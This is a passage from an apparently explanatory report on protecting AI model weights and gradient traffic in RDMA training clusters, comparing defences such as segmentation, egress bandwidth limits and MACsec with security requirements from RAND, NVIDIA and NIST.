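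Attestation can keep keys from a machine that starts with altered software, but it may miss an intruder who breaks in later. Splitting the model across machines reduces how much of it can be stolen from any one of them. Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of a model. At 10 megabits per second, sending A.X K2's 688 gigabytes out of the data centre would take more than six days. To catch false gradients, the training job has to check the gradient values themselves.

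These defences work best together. An operator of a rented RoCE cluster might use segmentation against co-tenants, firewalls and TLS at the start-up ports, and MACsec on links that leave the building, and give each job whole machines. This would require no new RDMA hardware except switches that support MACsec, and would leave the member node as the main threat.

### What do security requirements ask for?

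A 2024 report on securing AI model weights by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. For that level, RAND proposes completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on the bandwidth between systems that hold weights and the outside world, and special hardware to protect weights in use. It also recommends confidential computing more generally.

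An isolated network is a form of segmentation. Together with a bandwidth limit, it makes stolen weights hard to send out, even if an intruder can read them on the fabric. It does less against sabotage, because an attacker on a member node can alter a gradient without sending anything out.

NVIDIA's 2026 requirements for AI clouds go further, at least as written. *Security and Identity Management* calls for "encryption and mutual authentication" on all traffic between machines inside the data centre and on traffic entering or leaving it. It gives mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity, as an example but accepts an equivalent. It separately requires physical or logical isolation between tenants.

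Read literally, "all" includes gradients on the training fabric. But the requirement does not mention RDMA, InfiniBand or RoCE, and mutual TLS cannot protect RDMA traffic, which bypasses the software that runs TLS. A provider could meet the requirement on Ethernet by encrypting traffic in the network card, but this would be much harder on InfiniBand, which IPsec and MACsec do not support. A provider might conclude that the requirement covers only ordinary services, so a customer should ask how the provider interprets it.

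NVIDIA also requires MACsec on links between a provider's data centre and NVIDIA's own sites. Providers must filter traffic by address, port and protocol, and say which device enforces the rules and where it sits in the path of the packets. This disclosure is useful for RDMA, which bypasses firewalls in the operating system. However, these filters cannot tell one RoCE v2 connection from another.

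NIST asks for less than NVIDIA, because its 2025 draft for supercomputers allows a private network in place of internal encryption. The two documents are for different readers, since a supercomputer usually serves one organisation, while an AI cloud serves many unrelated customers. Still, a provider that uses only segmentation could meet NIST's draft advice but not NVIDIA's rule.

In May 2024 OpenAI called for GPUs that can prove their identity cryptographically, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. It also called for stronger isolation of networks and tenants. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth to make stealing weights harder. Neither company said in its announcement whether it encrypts or authenticates RDMA traffic between its own training machines.
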